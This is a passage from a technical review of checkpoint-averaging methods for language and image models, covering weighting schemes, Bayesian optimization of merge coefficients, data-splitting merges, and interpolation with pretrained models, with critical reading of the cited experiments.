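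Unequal weights reduce noise less than equal weights do, but they are worthwhile if the checkpoints differ enough in quality. Suppose two checkpoints have independent errors that average zero, and their expected losses are 0.010 and 0.020 above the minimum. On a quadratic loss, their equal average is 0.0075 above the minimum. The best weights are inversely proportional to the excess losses, so ⅔ and ⅓, and they reduce the excess to 0.0067. This is only 0.0008 lower than with equal weighting, even though one checkpoint's excess loss is twice the other's.

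Finding those weights is also difficult, because a developer sees only the total losses, say 1.010 and 1.020, and does not know that the minimum is 1.000. Tempered posterior weights have the ideal ratio of two to one when τ is about 69. At τ = 500, the better checkpoint gets 99% of the weight and the excess loss rises to 0.0099. Relative to equal weighting, this increases the loss by almost three times as much as the ideal weights would reduce it.

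### Perplexity weights for translation models

Gao and colleagues tested posterior-style weighting on translation models, weighting each checkpoint in proportion to PPL^(−τ), where PPL is its perplexity on development data. These weights are the tempered posterior with equal priors. They call τ a temperature, but raising it concentrates the weights, which is the opposite of what raising the temperature T does in exponential weighting.

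One test averaged the last 40 checkpoints of a German–English model, deliberately including some poor early ones. The result was close to the equal average of all 40 when τ was very small, and close to the best single checkpoint when τ was very large. A suitable τ in between raised the translation score about as much as an equal average of well-chosen checkpoints did.

The weighting had in effect selected the better checkpoints. At τ = 20, for example, a checkpoint with a perplexity of 6 gets less than 3% of the weight of one with a perplexity of 5, so it contributes little to the average. A checkpoint with a perplexity of 5.05 still gets 82% of that weight. A developer can therefore include too many checkpoints without the worst ones affecting the average much, but still has to choose τ.

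When Gao and colleagues started from the ten best checkpoints of an English–Romanian model, changing τ made little difference. They plot scores on the test data without giving exact gains, but even the best τ chosen in hindsight from those plots is little better than equal weights.

Other ways of setting the coefficients did no better. Gao and colleagues adjusted the weights of two checkpoints by gradient descent on development data, which moved weight towards the better checkpoint but brought little improvement. They also tried a grid of coefficients for three checkpoints, and the score barely changed except where one checkpoint had almost all the weight. On Chinese–English translation, averaging could add 0.4 BLEU points, but tuning the coefficients added nothing further.

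The two-checkpoint example predicts a flat region for checkpoints of similar quality. The experiments covered six language pairs with 150,000 to 17 million training examples, so the finding does not depend on one dataset. However, all the models were translation models, and most instruction-tuning runs are much shorter.

### Weights from training loss and training step

*Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* tests a different rule on language models, including an instruction-tuned one. Metrics-Weighted Averaging (MWA) ranks the checkpoints from best to worst, starting at rank 0. If ℓ_k is the training loss of checkpoint k and r_k its rank, loss weighting uses

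φ_k = p^(q^r_k) / ℓ_k, with w_k = φ_k / Σ φ_j

Step weighting ranks later checkpoints higher and replaces 1/ℓ_k with the training step s_k:

φ_k = p^(q^r_k) × s_k

The penalty factor p is below 1 and q is above 1, so lower-ranked checkpoints lose more weight. Without the penalty, losses of 0.50 and 0.51 would give nearly equal weights of 50.5% and 49.5%. With p = 0.7 and q = 1.5 (an illustrative value, since the study does not state its own), ten checkpoints with nearly equal losses have an effective number of 4.5.

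The penalty in these weights depends only on rank, so a checkpoint that is worse by 0.0001 loses as much weight as one that is worse by 0.1. The weights are therefore not posterior probabilities, even tempered ones, because a posterior would give the first checkpoint almost the same weight as the best. Another problem is that memorization lowers the training loss.

The experiments used low-rank adapters for Gemma-2B, a small language model. One adapter was trained on math problems. Another, for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, was trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives scores on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K word problems, and the combined score on ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, which test for toxic and false statements. The merges left out the final checkpoint of each run.

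| Model | GSM-Plus (%) | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best loss-weighted average | 19.58 | 49.20 |
| Equal average of the same checkpoints | 19.04 | 48.91 |
| Last checkpoint in the average | 18.50 | 48.72 |
| Final checkpoint of the run | 19.08 | 48.63 |
| Final checkpoint, tested on other hardware | 18.54 | 48.98 |

The equal average's GSM-Plus score is calculated from the 2.84% relative gain that the study reports for loss weighting over equal weighting. The abstract claims up to 5% higher accuracy than the equal average, but the 5.05% in the results is the relative gain over the last checkpoint in the average, on a combined score for GSM8K and GSM-Plus. On that combined score, the relative gain over the run's final checkpoint was 1.76%, or 0.4 percentage points.

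Loss weighting beat equal weighting by 0.54 points on GSM-Plus and 0.29 points on the combined toxicity and truthfulness score. Running the same final checkpoint on different hardware changed its scores by 0.54 and 0.35 points, so these gains are no larger than the variation from hardware. On ToxiGen alone, the equal average scored slightly higher than the best loss-weighted one.

The study also chose its windows and penalty factors on the benchmarks it reports. The procedure was:

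1. Score equal averages of the last 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 checkpoints on the benchmark.
2. Take the best one or two and try wider spacing between checkpoints.
3. Take the best one or two of all these averages.
4. Apply loss and step weighting to each, with several penalty factors, and score the results on the same benchmark.

Each shortlisted equal average was thus compared with several weighted versions of itself. If five equally good models have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the one with the highest score will appear about 0.6 points better than it is, on average. Similar merges make many of the same mistakes, so the bias would be smaller here, but the measured gains are also small.

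The five best mathematics models all used unequal weights, but those weights had little in common. One used step weighting with p = 1, which is almost an equal average because it gives the last ten checkpoints an effective number of 9.5. Another used p = 1.05. A factor above 1 violates the formula's condition and shifts weight back towards older checkpoints, contrary to the purpose of step weighting. Since such different weights all succeeded, the exact coefficients seem to have mattered little.

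For instruction tuning, the experimenters trained the adapter for 89,199 steps on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses. They measured only the loss on part of that dataset and did not test whether the model followed instructions better. They tried several penalty factors, and with p = 0.75, loss weighting over the last ten checkpoints gave a lower loss than equal weighting. DARE-TIES, a merging method that randomly drops parts of each update and resolves conflicting signs, matched or beat MWA on loss.

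### Bayesian optimization searches for coefficients

Bayesian optimization uses a posterior over how well a merged model would score at each possible coefficient. Unlike Bayesian model averaging, it does not assign probabilities to the checkpoints themselves, so a coefficient of 0.88 does not mean that one checkpoint is 88% likely to be right.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining*, used it to merge pairs of pretraining checkpoints. The search works as follows:

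1. Merge the two checkpoints with a few coefficients and score the results on held-out data.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, which predicts a score and an uncertainty for every untried coefficient.
3. Choose the coefficient that looks most promising, for instance the one with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Merge with that coefficient, score the result, add it to the data and repeat.

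Expected improvement is higher for coefficients with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. If a coefficient's predicted score equals the best so far and has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its expected improvement is 0.2 points, compared with zero if there were no uncertainty. Every round requires evaluating another complete model, whereas equal weighting requires no evaluations.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of Baichuan2-7B and DeepSeek 7B. The table gives average scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese knowledge tests.

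| Checkpoints merged (trillions of training tokens) | Better checkpoint (%) | Equal average (%) | Searched coefficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, 1.98 and 2.20 | 47.15 | 46.37 | 48.13 |
| Baichuan2, 2.20 and 2.42 | 46.64 | 46.80 | 48.02 |
| DeepSeek, 1.4 and 1.6 | 34.05 | 35.37 | 35.97 |
| DeepSeek, 1.8 and 2.0 | 39.84 | 39.57 | 40.36 |

The searched coefficients beat equal weights by 0.6 to 1.8 points, a larger gain than any weighting by perplexity or loss has achieved. The gain did not depend on tuning the coefficient separately for each benchmark. When Liu and colleagues chose it on C-Eval, one of the Chinese tests, the merged model scored about as well on the other three benchmarks as models with coefficients tuned for them.

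Most of the advantage for that pair came from GSM8K, where the model with the C-Eval coefficient scored 24.4% and the equal average scored 20.9%. But the GSM8K scores are not stable. The same unmerged Baichuan2 checkpoint, at 2.20 trillion tokens, scored 21.99% in one comparison and 19.64% in another. More held-out data did not improve the search. C-Eval scores varied between 55.8% and 56.6% as the held-out set grew, and the smallest set gave the best result.

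Liu and colleagues also scored 100 coefficients for each of two pairs of Baichuan2 checkpoints. For the pair at 1.54 and 1.76 trillion tokens, which differed greatly in quality, 13% of the coefficients produced a merged model that beat the better checkpoint. For the pair at 2.20 and 2.42 trillion tokens, which were about equally good, 76% did. Careful weighting thus matters most when one checkpoint is clearly worse, as it did in the translation experiments. In another search, the best coefficients for the better checkpoint were between 0.87 and 0.89. A coefficient of 0.88 gives an effective number of checkpoints of 1.27, so the merged model was mostly the better checkpoint.

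The checkpoints in these pairs were roughly 200 billion training tokens apart, so some of the difference between them was probably real progress. Late checkpoints from an instruction-tuning run with a falling learning rate differ much less, so searching for the best weights has less room to improve on equal weighting.

### When the loss is the wrong score

A posterior scores checkpoints by likelihood, but developers usually want accurate or useful answers. *Model Fusion through Bayesian Optimization in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that an average of checkpoints can do well on the first measure and less well on the second. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect paraphrases and mapped its loss and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the plane through three checkpoints. The equal average had a good loss but a lower F1 score than the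 best checkpoint. Some unequal averages of the same three checkpoints had higher F1 scores.

In a comparable experiment with an image classifier, the maps of loss and error were similar, and the equal average did well on both. Jang and colleagues conclude that equal averaging suits image models better than language models. Their illustration uses only one dataset of each kind, so it shows that a mismatch can occur but is weaker evidence that mismatches are common. It still raises a problem for posterior-style weights, because a better estimate of each checkpoint's likelihood would not help if likelihood is a poor guide to answer quality.

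Jang and colleagues instead search for coefficients that do well on both loss and the task's own metrics. They take 15 evenly spaced checkpoints from the second half of one fine-tuning run and use multi-objective Bayesian optimization to choose the coefficients. At each step, they try coefficients likely to expand the set of best trade-offs, meaning models that no other model beats on every measure. They keep loss as an objective because they found it a useful guide despite its weak correlation with the metrics.

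Jang and colleagues report considerable improvements on several language tasks with RoBERTa, T5 and LLaMA. These results are for the full method, which also uses Bayesian optimization to find good training settings, so they are weaker evidence about weighting than a comparison of different weights for the same checkpoints would be.

### Learning what each checkpoint contributes

A checkpoint's own score does not measure how much it would improve an average. Suppose the loss is ½θ² and three checkpoints have θ = 1, 1.2 and −3. The third has the highest loss, but it is the only one on the other side of the minimum. Equal weighting gives an average of −0.27, with a loss of 0.04. Weights proportional to exp(−loss) give the third checkpoint only 1% of the weight, so the average is 1.05, with a loss of 0.55. Weights proportional to exp(−0.1 × loss) favor low-loss checkpoints less strongly and give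 an average of 0.06, with a loss of 0.002. Score-based weighting can therefore do better or worse than equal weighting on the same checkpoints, depending on how strongly it favors low loss.

Learned soups avoid this problem by adjusting the coefficients to lower the loss of the averaged model itself. The original method of Wortsman and colleagues needed all the models in memory. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, made this cheaper by writing the merged model as

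θ = θ̄ + Σ α_k(θ_k − θ̄)

where θ̄ is the equal average. The slope of the loss with respect to α_k is then the gradient at the merged model multiplied by θ_k − θ̄ and summed over all parameters. The training program has to calculate that gradient only once for all the checkpoints. It can also update the coefficients in groups, loading a few models at a time. For 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, this cut peak memory from 249 to 18 gigabytes and the time to build the soup from about two hours to 13 minutes.

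The coefficients can be negative or greater than one, so they can't be interpreted as posterior probabilities. On ImageNet, the method scored 81.20% with one coefficient per model, only 0.17 points above the greedy soup. Separate coefficients for each layer raised the score to 81.62%.

For eight fine-tuned versions of a larger CLIP model, using one coefficient per model beat the greedy soup by only 0.06 points on ImageNet, while using separate coefficients for each layer beat it by 0.39. Weighting each checkpoint by a single posterior probability cannot produce the larger gain, because all of the checkpoint's layers get the same weight.

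Learned coefficients were more useful when good models were scarce. When Li and colleagues removed the 42 best of the 72 models, the greedy soup's accuracy fell from 81.03% to 79.70%, but the accuracy of the soup with layer-wise coefficients fell only from 81.62% to 81.01%. All these results are for images, and learning the coefficients requires labelled validation data.

*SeWA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns which checkpoints to keep, then averages them equally. Each checkpoint starts with a probability of being kept. The method repeatedly draws approximate yes-or-no decisions from these probabilities, averages the chosen checkpoints, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the averaged model's loss. At the end, it keeps the K checkpoints with the highest probabilities. These probabilities indicate which checkpoints are useful to select, not which checkpoint generated the data.

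The selection helped most on simulated robot movement, where training was unstable. An equal average of ten selected checkpoints did better than other averaging methods using up to 100, including evenly spaced and random selection. On CIFAR-100, selection helped the model reach good accuracy sooner but added little once training had nearly converged, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the checkpoints having nearly identical weights. Averaging of any kind improved only slightly on ordinary training in sorting news articles into four categories.

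### When equal weights are best

*Trajectory Soup* averages the best checkpoints from several training runs that start from one pretrained model. In its analysis, equal weights give the lowest noise variance of any non-negative weights if the runs are independent and equally noisy, and if each selected checkpoint has the same total covariance with the selected checkpoints from its run, itself included. Checkpoints from the same run can still be correlated under these conditions.

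Checkpoints from one run usually meet this condition only approximately. Suppose three successive checkpoints each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the first and last. Adding each checkpoint's variance to its covariances with the other two gives totals of 1.75, 2 and 1.75. The best weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, because the middle checkpoint shares more of its error with the others. These weights give a variance of 0.60, slightly below the 0.61 from equal weights, but finding them requires knowing the correlations, which can't be determined from the checkpoints' individual scores.

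The result accounts only for noise. If later checkpoints are better because the model is still learning, giving them more weight can move the average closer to the optimum and make up for the extra variance. *Trajectory Soup* addresses this by selecting checkpoints with low validation loss and averaging them equally.

Its experiments support that order. The main ones used checkpoints from three runs of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, with 600 billion tokens per run. The language model has 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. The table gives the average score over tests of knowledge, language, mathematics and coding.

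| Checkpoints used | Weights | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best from each run | Equal | 68.96 |
| Best from each run | Three schemes based on rank | 68.80–68.89 |
| Best from all runs together | Equal | 68.76 |
| Last from each run | Equal | 68.35 |
| All checkpoints | Equal | 68.60 |

Choosing different checkpoints changed the score by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while changing the weights changed it by 0.07 to 0.16. The comparison may slightly favor equal weights, because the experimenters picked the number of checkpoints that worked best with equal weights and used it for the other schemes too. But such small differences between weighting schemes are unlikely to matter to a developer, whichever scheme scores higher.

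Balance between runs also mattered. With 16 checkpoints from two runs, the score was highest when each run supplied eight and fell as the split became more uneven, up to 14 to two. The effective number of runs is two for an even split and 1.28 for a split of 14 to two. If one run were slightly better than the other, ranking all the checkpoints by loss could produce such an uneven split, and the average would lose much of the benefit of combining runs. Posterior weights would also tend to favor the better run.

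### The missing comparison

None of these experiments checks whether weighting instruction-tuned checkpoints by a posterior calculated from held-out responses beats an equal average on separate tests. Gao and colleagues used the posterior formula, but on translation models. Metrics-Weighted Averaging used instruction-tuned checkpoints but weighted them by training loss and rank.

A fair test would give both methods the same checkpoints, choose τ on one set of examples and score the merged models on another. It should include a pool without the worst checkpoints, because otherwise weighting could win simply by discarding them. It should measure response quality as well as loss, because Jang and colleagues found a mismatch between the two.

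The test would need many questions. If exactly one of two merged models is correct on 5% of questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 questions. Detecting a gain of half a point at two standard errors would take about 8,000 questions. The test would also need several training runs to show that the gain was not specific to one of them.

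## Does averaging improve instruction-tuned models?

Averaging usually raises the benchmark scores of instruction-tuned models, though rarely by more than three points. Part of the gain comes from keeping the model closer to its starting checkpoint, which preserves abilities that fine-tuning would damage. Keeping the model closer to that checkpoint can also undo some of the instruction tuning. Few experiments show how much of the gain is due to averaging itself, and few test averaged models on open-ended requests.

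### The alignment tax

Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, but it can also lower scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, or make the model overconfident. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It could occur because the model learns patterns specific to one dataset, such as a fixed answer format, or memorizes individual examples. Tasks may also conflict, as when one dataset has one-word answers and another has long explanations. Fine-tuning may also overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

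Averaging could help with all of these. It keeps the changes that the models' updates share and shrinks those specific to each model. This weakens behaviors that only one model learned and keeps the average closer to the pretrained model.

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, looked for the cause of the alignment tax. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on increasing amounts of TÜLU-V2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 instructions and responses from 11 sources. Scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose at first and then fell. Scores still fell when they removed low-quality examples or mixed in an equal amount of pretraining text, so they concluded that neither bad data nor forgetting was the main cause.

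They suspected habits peculiar to the dataset instead. To test this, they trained on nine tenths of the data, one tenth at a time, and compared how much the loss fell on the training data and on the remaining tenth. The loss fell about equally on both at first, but eventually it fell nearly 20 times as much on the training data. By the end, most of the improvement on the training data came from rare words and symbols.

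A ratio of 20 may reflect only small changes in loss. For example, the ratio is 20 if the training loss falls by 0.02 and the validation loss falls by 0.001. The experiment shows that the model increasingly learned things that did not generalize, but it does not show that this caused the lower benchmark scores.

### Splitting the data at random

Disperse-Then-Merge randomly splits the data into four parts and fine-tunes a separate copy of the pretrained model on each, generally with low-rank adapters. It then averages the four models equally. Each example is used in only one run, so the total amount of training is about the same as for one model trained on all the data.

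The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. The first column is the mean score on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, reading, coding and truthfulness. MT-Bench and Vicuna-bench use open-ended questions, and another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Nine benchmarks (%) | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 30.1 | – | – |
| One model trained on all the data | 32.9 | 4.86 | 6.26 |
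| Soup of models trained on all the data | 32.6 | 5.04 | 7.48 |
| Average of four models, one per part | 34.5 | 5.19 | 6.60 |

Averaging the four models beat ordinary fine-tuning on all nine benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. Some gains were tiny, such as one more problem solved out of 164 on HumanEval, a coding test. The soup had a lower average benchmark score but did far better on Vicuna-bench. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its models having seen all the data, which also means the soup needed several times as much training.

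These open-ended scores are valuable because instruction tuning is meant to improve such answers. Metrics-Weighted Averaging, by contrast, measured only validation loss in its instruction-tuning test. But the split models scored higher on one open-ended test and the soup on the other, so the results do not show whether splitting the data is a good idea.

The dataset-habit explanation is also doubtful. Random parts contain the same sources in about the same proportions, so a habit common to a whole source would appear in all four models, and averaging would not remove it. Grouping similar examples should separate such habits better. Fu and colleagues tried six kinds of text clustering, and the benchmark means ranged from 32.9% to 34.0%, all below the random split's 34.5%.

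Reduced memorization or a smaller update would explain the results at least as well. The main comparison omits a model trained on only a quarter of the data and a fully trained model with its weights moved partway back to their pretrained values. Including either would have shown how much of the gain requires averaging.

More elaborate merging did not help. Fisher merging, task arithmetic, TIES (which trims parts of each update) and DARE (which randomly drops parts) had mean scores of 33.2% to 34.1%. On MMLU, the average of the four models scored 50.43% and an ensemble of the same models scored 50.39%, so averaging parameters lost no accuracy. The averaged model was right on almost every question that all four models answered correctly, and it usually corrected mistakes that only one of them made, as an ensemble would be expected to do.

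With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2's scores fell from an earlier peak but stayed above the pretrained model's on all nine benchmarks. The loss was clearer with Mistral-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on four of the nine benchmarks, while the averaged model beat the pretrained one on eight. Averaging was less reliable with little data. On LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples, it lowered the MMLU score from 46.7% to 46.3% but raised the scores on three other tests.

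### Splitting by conflict between tasks

Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, choose the split deliberately. Their method, MERIT, puts datasets that pull the model in different directions into different groups:

1. For each dataset, calculate the average gradient at the starting checkpoint from up to 200 examples.
2. Compare the directions of every pair of gradients. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
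3. Find the main lines of disagreement with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which data vary most.
4. Divide the datasets along one, two or three of these lines, which gives two, four or eight groups with similar numbers of examples.
5. Fine-tune one model per group and average the models once at the end.

The groups can train on separate computers that never communicate, which is useful when the connections between them are slow.

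Choi and Kim support the split with the quadratic formula for the gain from averaging. If each of two models takes one step of size η, g₁ and g₂ are the mean gradients of their groups, and H is the curvature matrix, then

mean loss of the two models − loss of their average = (η²/8)(g₁ − g₂)ᵀH(g₁ − g₂)

The gain is largest when the groups disagree in directions where the loss changes steeply. But this gain is measured against the separate models, and a developer wants to know whether averaging improves on joint training.

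Suppose four equally large datasets have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for one parameter, with a curvature of 1 and η = 0.1. Grouping 3 with 1 and −1 with −3 gives mean gradients of 2 and −2, and a gain of 0.02. Grouping 3 with −3 and 1 with −1 gives mean gradients of zero and no gain. The steps cancel in both cases, so the averaged model is the same, and the first split has a larger gain only because its separate models are worse. In this approximation every balanced split gives the same average, so any support for splitting by conflict must come from the experiments.

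The main experiment used 136 further tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model for images and text that had already been instruction-tuned. The table shows the mean of eight benchmarks and the two scores that changed most. LLaVA-Wild contains open-ended questions about pictures, and TextVQA tests whether the model can read text in them.

| Method | Eight benchmarks | LLaVA-Wild | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
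| Starting checkpoint | 53.7 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Joint training, one pass | 54.3 | 41.9 | 68.0 |
| Joint training, two passes | 54.7 | 42.8 | 63.4 |
| Soup of two models trained on all the data | 55.4 | 45.0 | 68.9 |
| Average over eight random groups | 54.5 | 42.2 | 73.7 |
| MERIT, eight groups | 57.0 | 52.0 | 75.2 |

Choi and Kim controlled this comparison well. MERIT used as much training data as one pass of joint training, and they tuned the batch size only for the joint runs. MERIT scored higher with all five random seeds. With eight random groups, the score was only 54.5, so splitting and averaging alone do not explain the result. MERIT's 57.0 is the best score from three versions tested on the same benchmarks, but the versions with two and four groups also scored higher than joint training, at 55.2 and 55.7.

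LLaVA-Wild and TextVQA account for about four fifths of the improvement over joint training. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.7 points. The random groups already achieved most of the improvement on TextVQA, so the conflict split itself helped mainly on LLaVA-Wild. Joint training had made the model's answers there too short, because many training tasks call for brief answers. MERIT largely avoided this loss but did not improve on the starting checkpoint.

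A smaller total update may again be part of the explanation. With four groups, the averaged model was 2.6 times closer to the starting checkpoint than the jointly trained model after one pass. Its training loss was also higher, at 1.17 compared with 0.56. Updates from conflicting groups may cancel more than updates from random groups, and so preserve more of the original conversational style. Moving the jointly trained model back toward the starting checkpoint until it is as close as the averaged model would test this explanation.

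The advantage was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.6 million examples. In three runs, MERIT beat joint training by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Starting from a stronger checkpoint, MERIT scored 61.5 and joint training scored 60.9, but this lead came entirely from LLaVA-Wild, where MERIT was 16 points ahead. Joint training averaged 1.6 points higher on the other seven benchmarks, and was 6.7 points ahead on mathematical questions about images.

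Choi and Kim fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 66 text tasks. Joint training scored 57.6% on average over eight benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for training on four random groups and averaging the models, and 58.4% for MERIT with four groups. With two groups, the random split scored slightly higher than MERIT. Training on separate parts of the data and averaging therefore helped a little, but it hardly mattered how they divided the data. Fu and colleagues found much the same with text clustering. None of Choi and Kim's benchmarks tests open-ended instruction following.

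### Token counts as posterior weights

MERIT gives each model a coefficient equal to its group's share of the training tokens:

w_k = N_k / Σ N_j

The product of Gaussian posteriors that underlies Fisher merging leads to the same weights. If each token adds the same curvature h, a group with N_k tokens gives a precision of N_k h. The peak of the product is then

θ* = Σ N_k h θ_k / Σ N_k h = Σ w_k θ_k

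With 3 million tokens in one group and 1 million in another, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. If each token in the second group added three times as much curvature as one in the first, the two models should have equal weight. Tokens in the same response are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would, but this cancels out if the proportional reduction is similar in every group.

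The derivation also assumes that the data far outweigh the prior. Otherwise, counting the prior once per group would keep the average too close to the starting checkpoint. That closeness would be an error if the aim were to reproduce joint training, but reproducing joint training would have given worse results on LLaVA-Wild.

Token weights reflect how much data each model learned from, so they suit models trained on different datasets. For checkpoints trained on the same data, the only basis for weighting one more heavily is that later checkpoints have seen more of it.

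The experiments provide little evidence on whether token weights are better than equal ones. MERIT gives its groups similar numbers of examples, so the coefficients should usually be fairly even. Choi and Kim's comparison of merging methods did not include equal weighting. In that comparison, token weighting averaged 55.5 and the best of four more elaborate methods, all used with default settings, averaged 50.4. In a separate check of the loss between models, a mixture of two of the four models had a loss of 1.79, compared with 1.97 for the average of all four, so weighting by data volume does not minimize the loss of the averaged model.

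### Averaging with the pretrained model

The simplest average needs only the model before and after instruction tuning:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_pretrained + λθ_instruct

Here λ is the averaging coefficient of the instruction-tuned model. This is the WiSE-FT method from image classification.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied averaging to public models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models' weights, but straight-line averaging gave similar results. The instruction-tuned models include any later alignment training their developers did, so the results are not specific to supervised fine-tuning.

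Instruction tuning changed the seven Gemma and Qwen models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most three points, but their calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

Averaging recovered part of this loss. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. IFEval automatically checks whether a response meets explicit requirements, such as a minimum length. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and higher scores mean safer output.

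| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval (%) | Hardest MATH problems (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the average was more accurate than either original model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and much better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one. Hu and colleagues call such averages superior because they improve both measures. But the same average scored 36 points lower than the instruction-tuned model on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and it was no safer than the pretrained model on ToxiGen.

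A coefficient of 0.9 kept nearly all of the IFEval score and improved MMLU-Pro accuracy by 1.6 points, but the ToxiGen score fell by 28 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points on ToxiGen at the same coefficient. Hu and colleagues argue that no average is less safe than the pretrained model, which is already public, but every Qwen average scored one to three points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. In any case, a developer replacing an instruction-tuned model would care more about the drop from that model's score.

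Hu and colleagues trained no new models, so extra training and data splitting cannot confound their results. They picked the best of nine coefficients using the test benchmarks, which slightly exaggerates the peak scores. The accuracy gain for the 12-billion-parameter model does not depend on this choice, since every coefficient tested from 0.1 to 0.7 produced a model that beat both originals on MMLU-Pro. Gains were marginal for the smallest models.

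Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant chosen on labelled data, is a simpler way to reduce overconfidence. It does not change the ranking of the answers, so it would not reduce accuracy or instruction following on tasks that use only the top answer. Hu and colleagues point out that it cannot improve accuracy or the variety of generated text, but they did not compare its calibration with that of averaging.

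Averaging did improve open-ended generation. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, some averaged models gave responses that were more varied than the instruction-tuned model's and still useful. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts groups of people's answers to survey and experiment questions, the best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the pretrained one. These gains in diversity and prediction do not offset the IFEval losses.

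### Overadaptation

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that averaging with the pretrained model can improve open-ended answers too. They use "overadaptation" for fine-tuning that follows its training data so closely that it does worse even on the task it was meant to improve. (They also call the method an ensemble, although they average parameters.)

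Researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models on Dolly, an instruction dataset, with a penalty that kept the parameters small or close to their pretrained values. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on parameter size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
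| The same, averaged | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained model | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised scores in all six comparisons by 0.07 to 0.29 points on the ten-point scale. Scores from five repetitions of one averaged Llama model had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gains for Llama could partly be noise, while those for Qwen and Gemma are harder to dismiss as noise. Averaging did not reduce general knowledge. In a test with a low-rank adapter for Llama, it raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 and left MMLU almost unchanged at 65.3%.

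Hao and colleagues chose the averaging coefficient from nine values by the loss on 600 examples that GPT-4 had written in the style of MT-Bench. These examples resembled the test more than the Dolly training data did, though they were not the test questions. Averaging therefore had an extra setting that they could adjust to MT-Bench-style questions. A developer with only ordinary validation data might gain less from averaging.

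Their explanation is a trade-off between two errors. Suppose the pretrained value of a parameter is wrong for the new task by b, while the fine-tuned value is right on average but has variance v because the training data are noisy. With τ as the coefficient of the fine-tuned model, the expected squared error of the average is

(1 − τ)²b² + τ²v

which is smallest at τ = b²/(b² + v). If b² is 4 and v is 1, the best coefficient is 0.8 and the error is 0.8, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned model and 4 for the pretrained one. The same formula gives a posterior mean if the pretrained value is the center of a Gaussian prior with variance b². Interpolation can therefore be a Bayesian estimate, with a coefficient that depends on how much the new data should move the model.

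Hao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. In their setting, the right kind of averaging lowers both the error on the new task and the combined error on the old and new tasks. The guarantee for the new task applies only when the penalty during fine-tuning is below σ²/(nζ), where σ² is the noise in the data, n is the number of examples and ζ is the typical squared difference per parameter between the tasks.

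If the pretrained model has captured what the tasks share and their differences are Gaussian, regression with a distance penalty set at this threshold already gives the posterior mean. Averaging thus makes up for a penalty that is too weak, and there is no reason to expect it to help on the new task once the penalty is right. Hao and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and three learning rates, so finer tuning might have reduced the benefit of averaging. But trying another averaging coefficient takes only a new average and an evaluation, while trying another penalty requires a new training run.

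## How is averaging used in training on human preferences?

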